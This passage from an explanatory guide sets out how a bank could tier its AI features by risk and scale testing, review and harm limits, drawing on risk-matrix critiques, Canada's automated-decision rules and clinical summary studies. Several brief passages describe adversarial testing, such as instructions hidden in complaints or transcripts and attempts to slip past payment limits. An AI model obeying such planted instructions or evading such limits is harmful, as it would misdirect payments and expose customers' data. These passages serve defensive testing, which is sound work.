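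For use outside medicine, Burugupalli and colleagues suggest replacing patient impact with another measure of consequence and recalibrating the thresholds. The bank could, for example, keep the thresholds and the floors, and set the consequence multiplier at 1 for effects on staff, 1.25 for indirect effects on customers, 1.5 for direct effects on customers' money or credit, and 3 for danger to life.

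| Feature | Step | Reversibility | Transparency | Consequence | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Low |
| Staff assistant | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 6.25 | Moderate |
| Loan recommender | 6 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 14.1 | High |
| Refund agent | 7 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 19.7 | High |

The order looks right, but several entries are debatable. The recommender gets 1.25 for reversibility because the customer can decline the offer. An assessor who thought mainly of customers who had already borrowed would choose 1.5, which raises the score to 16.9 but doesn't change the tier. The refund agent gets 1.5 because this multiplier also covers how easily someone can detect a mistake, and customers may not report overpayments.

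The refund agent scores just under the "very high" threshold of 20, and changing one judgement would put it over. The assessors placed it at step 7, which is for systems that carry out pre-approved actions. But the agent investigates a complaint and decides whether to pay, which fits step 8 at least as well and would give a score of 22.5. Even moving it half a step, to 7.5, would give 21.1. If the assessors kept it at step 7 but considered its decisions hard to contest, the transparency multiplier would rise to 1.5 and the score to 23.6.

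The multipliers matter as much as the judgements. Burugupalli and colleagues recalculated their four cases with smaller multipliers, mostly 1.1 and 1.25 in place of 1.25 and 1.5. Three of the four dropped a tier, though the highest and lowest cases remained the highest and lowest. With the smaller values, the bank's loan recommender would score 9.1, or moderate, and only the floor rule would keep it at high. They also tried larger values, 1.35 and 1.55, with which the refund agent would score 22.7 and become very high. They acknowledge that the values are illustrative and not derived from data, and that the factors may interact, for example because poor transparency matters more when an action is hard to reverse.

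The formula also leaves out volume and data sensitivity, which both matter to a bank. An agent that makes a million refunds a year scores the same as one that makes a hundred, and the summariser gets the lowest score of the four because the sensitivity of its data isn't counted. The floors are the part most worth copying, since they still apply if someone picks the wrong multiplier.

### The case against risk categories

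All three methods reduce judgements to a few categories. The best-known criticism of this practice is about a simpler tool, the risk matrix, a table that gives each combination of frequency and severity a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. Very different risks often get the same rating, and sometimes a smaller risk is rated higher than a larger one.

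Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. To illustrate with numbers, suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. Suppose also that more severe hazards are rarer, so that the two numbers always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium because it is high on only one scale. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low because it is low on both. But if risk is frequency times severity, the medium hazard has a risk of 0.09 and the low one has a risk of 0.14. In this example, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one.

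The pattern behind this problem is common because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, which makes those accidents rare. Vatanpour and colleagues checked for wrong rankings using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, as Cox would predict. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, and the researchers got a wrong ranking only after generating extra hazards from the trend in the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using risk matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. This is a mild test because it covers one small set of hazards and the severity figures were rough judgements in powers of ten.

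Tiers have the same poor resolution. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, argues that this problem affects any scoring method that uses ranges. In Canada's tool, for example, 87 points and 126 points both mean Level III. This would be a serious flaw if the bank used tiers to rank all its features or divide its safety budget, and Cox warns against allocating resources by category. It is less serious if a tier only sets the minimum evidence and the bank can always ask for more.

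Instead of using categories, the bank could estimate how often each error will happen and what it will cost, but before release it has almost no data for this. Even *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which argues against matrices, accepts that people favour them when data are scarce. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from European food-safety assessment, says matrices make assessments more consistent and easier for others to follow, but only if each output level has a clear meaning. A tier can have a clear meaning if everyone knows what evidence it requires.

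Cox's remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that severity and frequency ratings depend on personal interpretation, so different people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. The argument over step 7 or step 8 for the refund agent is a small example, and more arithmetic won't settle it. The bank can at least make the disputed judgement visible so that someone else can challenge it.

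### Features that outgrow their tier

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, object to fixed categories for a different reason. AI systems and people's reliance on them keep changing, so a tier that was right at release may not stay right. They describe credit-scoring tools that began as decision support but gradually came to determine the decision, because human reviewers increasingly deferred to them. The bank's staff assistant is at step 5 because an employee decides what to do with each answer. If employees start following the answers without thinking, step 5 is too low, even if the software hasn't changed.

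Their remedy is to keep measuring who makes the decisions, how independently the system works and who is accountable, and to adjust the oversight when a system approaches a threshold, such as the point at which people can no longer check every output. They compare this to body mass index, a continuous measurement with cut-offs at 25 and 30 that define "overweight" and "obese".

The obvious objection is that a company needs to know which rules apply to it. Engin and Hand answer that it would know the measurements, the current thresholds and the process for changing them, which is a different kind of certainty. They also warn against changing thresholds too often and would keep fixed tiers as a baseline, so they disagree with ordinary tiering less than it first appears. The weak point is measurement, since they concede that robust, validated measures of authority, autonomy and accountability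 still need to be developed. In the meantime, the bank can track simple signs, such as how often staff reject the assistant's advice.

Fixed categories also encourage people to design around them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that developers can break up or rebrand a high-risk system to avoid a threshold without making it much safer. At the bank, a team could split the refund agent into a tool that recommends refunds and an ordinary script that pays whatever the tool recommends. The AI part would drop from step 7 to step 5 or 6, but customers would receive the same payments. The bank can prevent this by assessing everything from the customer's complaint to the payment into their account as one feature.

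### A procedure the bank can use

The bank doesn't need a formula to assign tiers. Two people, one who knows the feature and one from outside the team, can sit down with the context-of-use statement and answer five questions, giving no credit for safeguards:

1. If an output is wrong and nobody notices, what is the worst that could plausibly happen, and to whom?
2. Who would notice, how soon, and how many cases could go wrong before then?
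3. Could the bank undo the harm?
4. Could the feature cause the harm by itself, using anything its credentials allow, or would a person have to act on its output first?
5. What is the most sensitive information it could expose?

If nobody knows the answer to a question, the two assessors assume the worst plausible one until somebody finds out. They then choose the highest tier in the table whose description fits the feature.

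| Tier | Description | The bank's feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wrong output is a nuisance that the user would probably notice and could put right | Meeting summariser |
| 2 | A wrong output could lead someone into a mistake that affects others, but the bank could correct it | Staff assistant |
| 3 | A wrong output could seriously harm a person or cause the bank a large loss, or the law lists the use as high-risk | Loan recommender |
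| 4 | The feature could cause harm as serious as in Tier 3 by itself, with nobody deciding in between | Refund agent |

A feature that could do serious harm belongs in Tier 3 or 4, even if its records are tidy and it has few users. The tier descriptions use words partly because numbers don't always help. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices did not always convey risks better than a short text did.

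Sensitive data adds a specific requirement but does not raise the tier by itself, although it would in ARC. The summariser stays in Tier 1, but the bank must show that it can't open a meeting that the person requesting the summary did not attend. Testing its summaries as strictly as loan recommendations would take a lot of work without helping to prevent a leak.

The refund agent belongs in Tier 4 even though disputed fees are small, because it could repeat a small mistake many times before anyone noticed, and with a payment clerk's login it could send far larger sums. The team could replace that login with one that can only return a fee to the account that paid it, and then ask for a new assessment. The agent's inherent risk would no longer include the permissions it had lost. This gives the team a reason to remove access, whereas Canada's deduction mostly rewards a department for reporting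 that it has processes in place.

Before settling on a tier, the assessors should change their least certain answer and see whether the tier changes. If it does, they can find out the answer or use the higher tier. A bank that wants a numerical measure can also calculate the VITAL score and have someone explain any large difference between the score and the table.

Finally, the assessors write down their reason, in a few sentences that someone outside the team could dispute. For the refund agent, it might read:

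> We assign the agent to Tier 4. It pays most refunds without a person's decision, and its login also allows other payments. If it misread one common type of fee, it could make about 1,700 wrong refunds before anyone noticed. We are least sure how much overpaid money the bank could recover, but a better estimate would not change the tier while the agent has this login.

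## Setting the evidence required at each tier

A tier has no effect until the bank decides what a team must produce before releasing a feature in it. There are eight main things the bank can ask for more of.

Four of them concern testing. Breadth is the range of situations the tests cover, such as types of fee, groups of customers and ways of writing a complaint. The number of cases determines how rare an error the bank can hope to rule out. A large number of cases can still lack breadth, since ten thousand disputes about overdraft fees don't test how the feature handles card fees. Realism is how closely the tests resemble actual use. A quiz on the fee schedule is unrealistic, while a test in a copy of the payment system, filled with badly written complaints, is about as realistic as a test can be before release. In adversarial testing, people try to make the feature fail, for example by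 hiding an instruction in a complaint.

The bank can also use more independent reviewers, ask for fuller documentation, monitor the feature more closely after release, and require approval from someone more senior. Seniority adds no evidence by itself, but an executive who would have to explain a bad loan to the regulator will probably ask harder questions than a product manager trying to meet a deadline.

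*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded scale for AI agents. Low-risk agents need only a light self-assessment. Moderate-risk agents need standardised tests and automated monitoring, and high-risk agents need extensive structured testing and documented human oversight. At the critical level, the developer also needs a formal safety analysis, adversarial testing by independent specialists, a regulator's approval where the law provides for it, and a person who can step in before harm becomes irreversible. Syed and colleagues note that nobody has yet tried the scale on a working agent. They put managing financial accounts one level below the top, which they reserve for irreversible harm. The bank's Tier 4 is stricter on this point.

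The table below combines that scale, Canada's rules for government departments and the sample-size calculation explained later in this section. No regulator has endorsed it. The entries are minimums, and each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it.

| What increases | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of testing | Ordinary use and known awkward cases | Every main topic and type of user | Every product and customer group affected | Every type of action, and failures in connected systems |
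| Cases with no serious error | 299 | 299, or more if the bank tolerates less than 1% | 2,995 | 2,995, plus limits on harm that hold even if the model fails |
| Realism | Past examples | Real questions from users | Past cases with known outcomes, then a supervised trial | A copy of the live systems, then a small live trial with low limits |
| Adversarial testing | Attempts to reach forbidden data | Attempts to obtain wrong or confidential answers | Attempts to provoke unfair or unsuitable results | Independent specialists attack every source of text the agent reads |
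| Reviewer | The team itself, using a checklist | A colleague outside the team | An internal independent reviewer | An internal independent reviewer and a third party |
| Documentation | Context of use, tier and test results | Known weaknesses | A report that an outsider could follow and dispute | Evidence that each limit on harm works |
| Monitoring | User reports and spot checks | Regular samples | Samples, complaints and outcomes for customers | Continuous, with an automatic halt |
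| Approval | The manager who owns the feature | Head of department | Senior executive | Executive committee |

A feature may need more than its tier requires, as the summariser does because it can open confidential meetings.

### Canada's requirements by level

Canada's federal government has used graded requirements for automated decisions since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department's score on a questionnaire determines which level of requirements it must meet. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

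In the next table, the peer review row follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (January 2025). The other rows follow the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft of the 2025 amendments, so the adopted wording may differ.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
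| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone, but people check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the system's output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Training | How to use the system and explain it in outline | As Level I | Also its technical aspects, with recurring courses | As Level III |
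| Approval | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | As Level I | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

These requirements rise unevenly. The requirement for human involvement changes only once, at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. Canada's 15% deduction for safeguards can move a system from Level III to Level II, so a department that earns it may no longer need a person to make that decision.

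The 2023 text of the Directive required no training at Level I and no specific approval at Levels I and II. The draft added both requirements. This is worth copying, because a named official who has to approve even the lowest-risk systems has a reason to check whether they are harmless.

Neither text sets a number of test cases or an acceptable error rate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains that systems at every level require testing, monitoring, legal advice and a way for people to challenge decisions. It suggests more frequent reassessment for systems at Levels III and IV and for those that handle many cases. But each department still decides how much testing is enough, so a Level IV system could reach ministers with two expert reports and little testing.

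The rule on final decisions would also exclude the bank's refund agent if it were at Level III or IV. Clerks would have to decide all of its million actions. At ten minutes each, this would take about 167,000 hours a year, or a hundred full-time clerks, and the bank would have little reason to build the agent. To let the agent pay most refunds alone, the bank would need other strong evidence that it can't do much harm.

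### How many tests a tolerated error rate requires

The bank can base the number of test cases on how many serious errors its managers would accept in a year. Dividing the accepted number of errors by the yearly volume gives a maximum error rate, which determines how many tests the team needs.

Suppose a feature makes serious errors at a rate p, and each test is an independent case drawn from the same mix as real use. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank wants a feature at the maximum rate to have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

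(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, if a feature makes no serious errors in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A feature with an error rate above this bound would make at least one serious error in at least 95% of such sets of n tests. The true rate could be far below 3/n, or even zero.

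The exact formula gives these numbers for three of the bank's features. The tolerances are illustrations.

| Feature | Serious errors tolerated in a year | Maximum rate | Tests needed, with no serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | 2,400 in 240,000 | 1% | 299 |
| Loan recommender | 50 in 50,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Refund agent | 10 in 1 million | 0.001% | 299,572, or about 300,000 |

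The summariser can have a fairly generous tolerance because most readers were at the meeting and can correct the summary. Someone could check all 299 summaries in about 50 hours, at ten minutes each. The recommender's 2,995 cases would take about 500 hours at the same speed, and each loan probably needs longer. That is a lot of work for a bank, but it is feasible.

Testing the refund agent at ten minutes per case would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for thirty people. The bank would also need 300,000 past disputes with reliable answers. If the vendor then updated the model, the result would no longer apply to the agent in use, and the thirty people might have to start again.

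A summariser that meets the limit can also fail the minimum test by chance. With a true error rate of 0.5%, half the maximum, it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a serious error. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A team that expects an occasional failure should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many failures it will allow. To support the same 1% limit, it needs 473 tests if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two.

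A team has to fix the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before it starts testing. Suppose it keeps running fresh sets of 299 tests, without changing the summariser, until one set has no failures. A summariser that gets 1% of cases wrong would pass a single set about 5% of the time, but it would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten sets. The reviewer therefore needs to see the failed runs as well as the successful one.

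### When a clean run misleads

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent, that they resemble real use and that someone scores them correctly. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the bank may have much weaker evidence than it would expect from the number of cases.

A team that is short of real complaints may reword the ones it has. Suppose its 300 test cases are really 30 complaints in ten versions each. If the agent handles all versions of a complaint alike, the bank has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. When the versions are similar but not interchangeable, statisticians can estimate how many independent tests they are worth:

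effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each complaint, and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ten versions and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 cases give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5.5%. A run with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the bank has to assume a value or, better, collect more complaints. Asking a language model to invent the cases can cause the same problem, and it is harder to notice because 300 invented complaints may look different but share a few plots.

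Even a random sample of real disputes can miss rare cases. If one dispute in 200 concerns the account of a customer who has died, there is a 22% chance that 299 random cases will include none. The bank can add such cases deliberately, but it should report their results separately, because they will then be more common in the test than in real use. A random sample for testing the loan recommender can likewise miss small groups of customers.

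If one complaint in a million is worded in a way that fools the agent, ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it repeatedly. Adversarial testing therefore needs its own line in the evidence table. It produces a list of weaknesses that testers found with a given amount of skill and time, and nobody can turn that list into an error rate.

Large test sets usually need an automated grader, often another language model, and the grader makes mistakes. If it detects 80% of serious errors, the summariser needs 373 tests with no reported errors, instead of 299, to support the 1% limit. If it detects half, the summariser needs 598. These corrections work only if the grader's misses are random. A grader built on the same model as the feature may misapply the same fee rule in the same way and approve every wrong refund of that type, however many tests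 are run.

The bank can test the grader on errors that people have already identified. If it catches 59 out of 59 independent, representative errors, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. False alarms also matter, because people would have to examine every flagged case to find the real errors. In 300,000 refunds, a grader that wrongly flags one correct refund in a thousand would produce about 300 false alarms, while an agent that only just met its limit would make about three serious errors.

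If developers see which test cases the feature failed and adjust its instructions until it passes, those cases no longer show how well it handles new complaints. The team therefore needs a separate set for the final count. A language model can also answer the same complaint differently on a second attempt, so running each case once may miss a failure that occurs only sometimes.

### Limits on harm in Tier 4

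Tests alone can't provide enough assurance for the refund agent. The bank could hardly afford to run 300,000 of them, and even if it did, test cases that are too alike or a flawed grader could easily invalidate the result. The bank also needs to limit the harm a wrong refund can do.

The most useful limits don't depend on the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the payment system refuses any refund above $50 and stops the agent when its refunds reach $80,000 in a day, and that the agent can't alter this system. If the average refund is $20, a normal day's total is about $55,000, which is well below the daily limit. Even if every decision were wrong, the bank could lose at most $80,000 for each day before someone noticed. That maximum holds for problems the earlier tests may not have covered, such as a new type of fee, a successful attack or a bad model update.

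Limits like these are also much easier to test, because engineers can read the code and try cases around the boundary, such as a refund of $50.00, one of $50.01, a second refund of the same fee, and a payment to a different account. They should also check that the agent has no other login that bypasses the rule. A few dozen such tests could give the bank more confidence about its largest possible loss than running the agent on thousands of sample disputes.

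A limit can also change how many errors the bank is willing to accept. After 2,995 tests without a serious error, the bank could say the agent's error rate is probably no higher than 0.1%, or 1,000 serious errors a year. That many wrong payments could be ruinous without a limit, but with a limit of $50 per payment they would cost at most $50,000, which the bank might accept. Customers who didn't receive money they were owed would still need a way to complain, because a limit on payments wouldn't help them.

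To keep its original tolerance of ten uncaught errors in a million, the bank can add a check on every refund and test the check separately. The rate of uncaught errors is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that the check misses. For example, if the agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of cases and the check misses 1% of them, the rate is 0.001%, which is the bank's limit. To support those two figures, the bank would need 2,995 clean tests of the agent and 299 planted errors that the check catches, or 3,294 cases instead of 300,000. Each upper bound has its own 5% chance of being too low, and keeping the combined chance to 5% raises the total to 4,056.

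This saving depends heavily on the planted errors resembling the agent's own. A false complaint clever enough to fool the agent may also fool the check, especially if the check is another language model reading the same text. If the check misses 10% of the agent's real errors, a hundred a year could get through instead of ten. A check that uses different information, such as the ledger entry for the original fee, is less likely to fail on the same cases as the agent.

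The bank also has to consider whether anyone could intervene in time. Syed and colleagues reject a single standard for how quickly a person must be able to override an agent, and would base the requirement partly on the fastest plausible route to harm. If the bank's refunds leave within seconds, a person watching a screen can stop almost none of them. Holding each refund for a few hours would give monitoring time to work, though customers would wait slightly longer for their money.

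### Proportionate evidence

A team can work out how much evidence is enough from the tolerated error rate, but it still has to choose among possible tests. The principle of proportionality in European Union law, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, can help with that choice. Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate the systemic risks those models pose, so regulators have to decide how much testing they can fairly demand.

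*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the three requirements to those evaluations. The paper was published in *Science* and grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of its authors work.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

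- Realistic: it reflects the conditions of actual use, including incomplete information and human behaviour.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- Specific: it measures something connected to the risk in question.
- Rigorous: it measures that thing validly and reliably.

A general reasoning benchmark would be a poor choice for the bank's refund agent because it isn't specific to refunds. A set of 50 simple disputes would be specific, but if every version of the agent gets all 50 right, the set isn't sensitive enough to show whether an update made the agent worse.

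An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. For example, the bank could test how the agent handles complaints by replaying old disputes with the names removed or by giving an outside firm access to live accounts. If both tests were equally informative, only the replay would count as necessary, because it is less intrusive. In practice, two tests rarely provide the same information, and Mougan and colleagues accept that comparing them takes judgement as well as measurement.

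Finally, an evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of what it reveals. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how confident people are in that estimate, and how much the company can afford. Hardship counts for less if the company caused it. For example, if the bank had failed to keep records of past disputes, the cost of collecting new ones would be a weak excuse for skipping the tests.

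Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's working conditions and covers more of an attack, but requires several connected systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. All three can pass the test of necessity, because each can be the cheapest way to get a certain level of information. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

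They generally advise starting with cheap, unintrusive tests and moving to more demanding ones if the first are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. The evaluators continue until they are confident enough in their estimate. Cheap tests are useful mainly when the model fails them. A model that can't exploit a flaw someone has pointed out is unlikely to find one by itself, but a model that succeeds may or may not be dangerous.

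The same sequence works for the bank, although failure here is bad news rather than good. If an agent makes serious errors in 5% of cases, 59 independent tests have a 95% chance of showing at least one. The team can run those tests in a day or two, then fix or abandon the agent before anyone builds a copy of the payment system. If the agent passes all 59, the bank knows only that the error rate is probably below about 5%, which would still allow 50,000 serious errors a year.

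The method has limits. Mougan and colleagues leave open how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable, and how to establish that two evaluations are equally effective. Their final step is a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", so two reasonable people could apply it and disagree. The legal principle also restrains a public authority, whereas the bank is setting its own requirements. The bank will feel the burden of a test more than the harm an error does to a customer, so someone outside the product team should judge whether a test is too burdensome.

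### Who should examine the evidence

Self-assessment is the cheapest way to examine evidence. The people who built a feature usually know most about its weak points, but they also want to release it. Employment and Social Development Canada gave contradictory answers about its own system, which shows that a self-assessment can be poor even when the public can read it. That risk is tolerable for a Tier 1 feature such as the summariser.

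An internal independent reviewer works for the bank, so they can see confidential records and question the developers without negotiating a contract. But the reviewer and the developers may answer to the same executive. The bank can reduce this problem if the reviewer reports to the risk department, has no bonus tied to the launch and can stop the release.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefer third-party reviewers because they reduce conflicts of interest and make the findings more credible, though outsiders may lack access to critical data. The paper's method includes interviews with people ranging from an organisation's leaders to those its system affects, a rubric for judging both the system and how the organisation built it, and a report template. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's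 tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence that the method is usable and can find problems specific to a system. Two trials can't establish that outsiders find more problems than a good internal team would.

A third party may also lack independence. A consultancy that wants next year's contract with the bank has a reason to be lenient. The Government of Canada lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, along with past involvement in the system and personal or professional ties. It advises departments to choose outside experts where they can, document a fair fee and pay it to the expert's institution if possible. It also warns against departments reviewing each other's systems, because each may be lenient with the other.

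Its guide is a useful model for running a review. The department chooses reviewers with technical and ethical expertise, normally with at least five years' relevant experience, and allows perhaps one to three months. The reviewers first check that the department assigned the right level. If they find a discrepancy, they stop until the department has dealt with it, because the level determines what else they should look for. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security and test evidence, and separate the major problems from the minor ones. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary before launch.

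The guide doesn't require reviewers to reproduce the department's results. In Tiers 3 and 4, the bank should have reviewers check the team's results, since a well-written report can describe a badly scored test. The reviewer could choose a hundred cases at random, score them without seeing the team's scores and investigate every disagreement. For the refund agent, the reviewer should also personally try to get past the payment limits.

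Outside review can vary in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Unlike the bank's tiers, which describe how much harm a feature could do, these levels describe how far an outsider can rely on an audit. The bank could ask its model vendor which level of audit it has undergone and give more weight to the vendor's safety claims if the level is high. But the audit would cover the vendor's systems and practices, so the bank would still need its own evidence that the agent refunds the right fees and can't exceed its limits.

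## Testing a summarisation feature

The bank's meeting summariser is in Tier 1, and its team can gather the evidence for a release in a couple of weeks. The smallest package that would justify one has five parts:

- the completed context-of-use statement
- a sample of about 300 real meetings, each with its transcript and summary
- an error guide that tells graders what to count and how to grade it
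- a named owner who can switch the summariser off
- a way for users to report errors

Engineers can send the summariser a few dozen requests to check that it won't open a meeting's transcript for someone who wasn't there. One of these requests can use a transcript that contains an instruction to fetch another meeting.

The team should draw the meetings at random from the past few months and take one summary from each, because two summaries of the same meeting will probably contain the same mistakes. Leaving out long meetings or bad recordings would make the summariser look better than it is. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that drafts clinical notes from consultations, warns that these products may work less well with some accents and regional dialects. The team should therefore check that its sample includes meetings from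 branches in different parts of the country.

Two graders with clearance to read confidential transcripts can mark the whole sample more consistently than 300 attendees could. They may still need to ask an attendee when a transcript looks wrong, for instance if it has "fifty" where someone said "fifteen".

A "report an error" button under each summary can send the owner the summary and the passage in question. The reports won't measure the error rate, because users report only the errors they notice, but they may reveal a new kind of error quickly.

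### Invented content, omission and distortion

Invented content is anything in a summary that the source doesn't support. A distortion takes something from the source and changes its meaning. An omission leaves out something the reader needs.

An iPhone feature that summarised news alerts produced clear examples of the first two. It invented content in one alert: before the world darts final had been played, it announced that Luke Littler had won, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). The software developer Willison (2024) shared an example of distortion, in which a headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested".

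*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists several kinds of distortion in summaries of financial text, including swapped names, wrong numbers, lost negations, confused dates and missing qualifiers. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, includes remarks attributed to the wrong speaker, an error that can assign a task to the wrong person in a meeting summary. Recent models still make such mistakes. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) records a GPT summary that reversed a research finding and a Claude summary that counted eight metrics in a paper that used seven.

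The financial list covers only claims that appear in the summary, so a bank that copied it would never count a missing decision. Omissions need a separate rule, because a one-page summary of an hour's meeting has to leave out nearly everything. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), annotators of meeting minutes judged whether the transcript supported each fact, and whether the person who wrote the human minutes had thought it worth recording. A fact such as the meeting's length could pass the first test and fail the second. To find omissions, the bank's graders can list every decision, task, owner and deadline in the transcript before opening the summary, then check whether the summary includes each one.

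Readers don't make such a list, so omissions are usually the hardest errors for them to notice. A reader might doubt an invented or distorted statement, but a summary with four of the five decisions reads as smoothly as a complete one. Even an attendee who remembers the fifth may assume that the group dropped it.

One experiment is a reason to be careful with this argument. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes giving 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and did about as well on omissions as on factual mistakes. Replying to a patient is a different task from reading minutes, but the bank shouldn't assume that its staff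 will catch most errors of any kind.

### Grading severity

The error guide turns the summariser's definition of a serious error (omitting, inventing or reversing a decision that someone will act on) into examples.

| Type | Minor | Serious |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Thanks the chair, though nobody did | Records a decision that nobody made |
| Omission | Leaves out a discussion that led nowhere | Leaves out a decision to freeze an account |
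| Distortion | Credits a passing comment to the wrong person | Turns "wait for the branch's records" into "waive the fee" |

Graders should rate each error by what a reader might do because of it, so a missing "not" can be serious even when an invented paragraph is minor. They should also ignore the chance that someone will catch the error.

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 ways a clinical summary can fail and provides five-point scales for each failure's frequency, severity and ease of detection. Reviewers tried the method on 36 hospital discharge summaries in two rounds and agreed more in the second. The bank can manage with two grades, but it should also grade in two rounds. Its graders can all mark the same 30 practice summaries, discuss every disagreement and revise the guide before they start on the 300.

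Written definitions seem to help AI graders too. Fox and colleagues measured how well two models agreed with each other when grading the importance of clinical details. Without a written guide, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a guide, a different pair of models grading different details reached 0.66, so the guide may not explain the whole difference.

### Error rates in clinical notes

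Researchers have studied summaries of medical consultations more closely than summaries of office meetings. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) was the largest manual study when it came out. The researchers ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. In each one, GPT-4 wrote notes on 25 primary-care consultations, making 450 notes in all. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two comparing each note with its transcript and a senior clinician settling disagreements. The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

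| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or distorted content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of these errors) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of these errors) |

These percentages make the notes look safer than they were, because a doctor relies on a whole note and the average note had 29 sentences. The 370 major errors average about 0.8 per note. Results also varied widely between experiments. In one, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, and the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 under an earlier prompt. So even a sensible-looking change to a prompt needs a new test.

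In the best experiment for omissions, the doctors found no major ones. But with only 25 notes, the share with a major omission could be as high as about 11% (the 95% upper bound). The researchers compared prompts on the same consultations, so the cases behind the reported results also helped them choose their best prompts. They were testing prompts for their own product, using a 2023 version of GPT-4.

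A more recent study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. The products wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, some with actors as patients and some from scripts. AI models searched the notes for errors. Two AI reviewers, one using a model that had also searched for errors, then tried to refute each important candidate error, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these. Two doctors, one of them independent of the study, upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors they checked between them.

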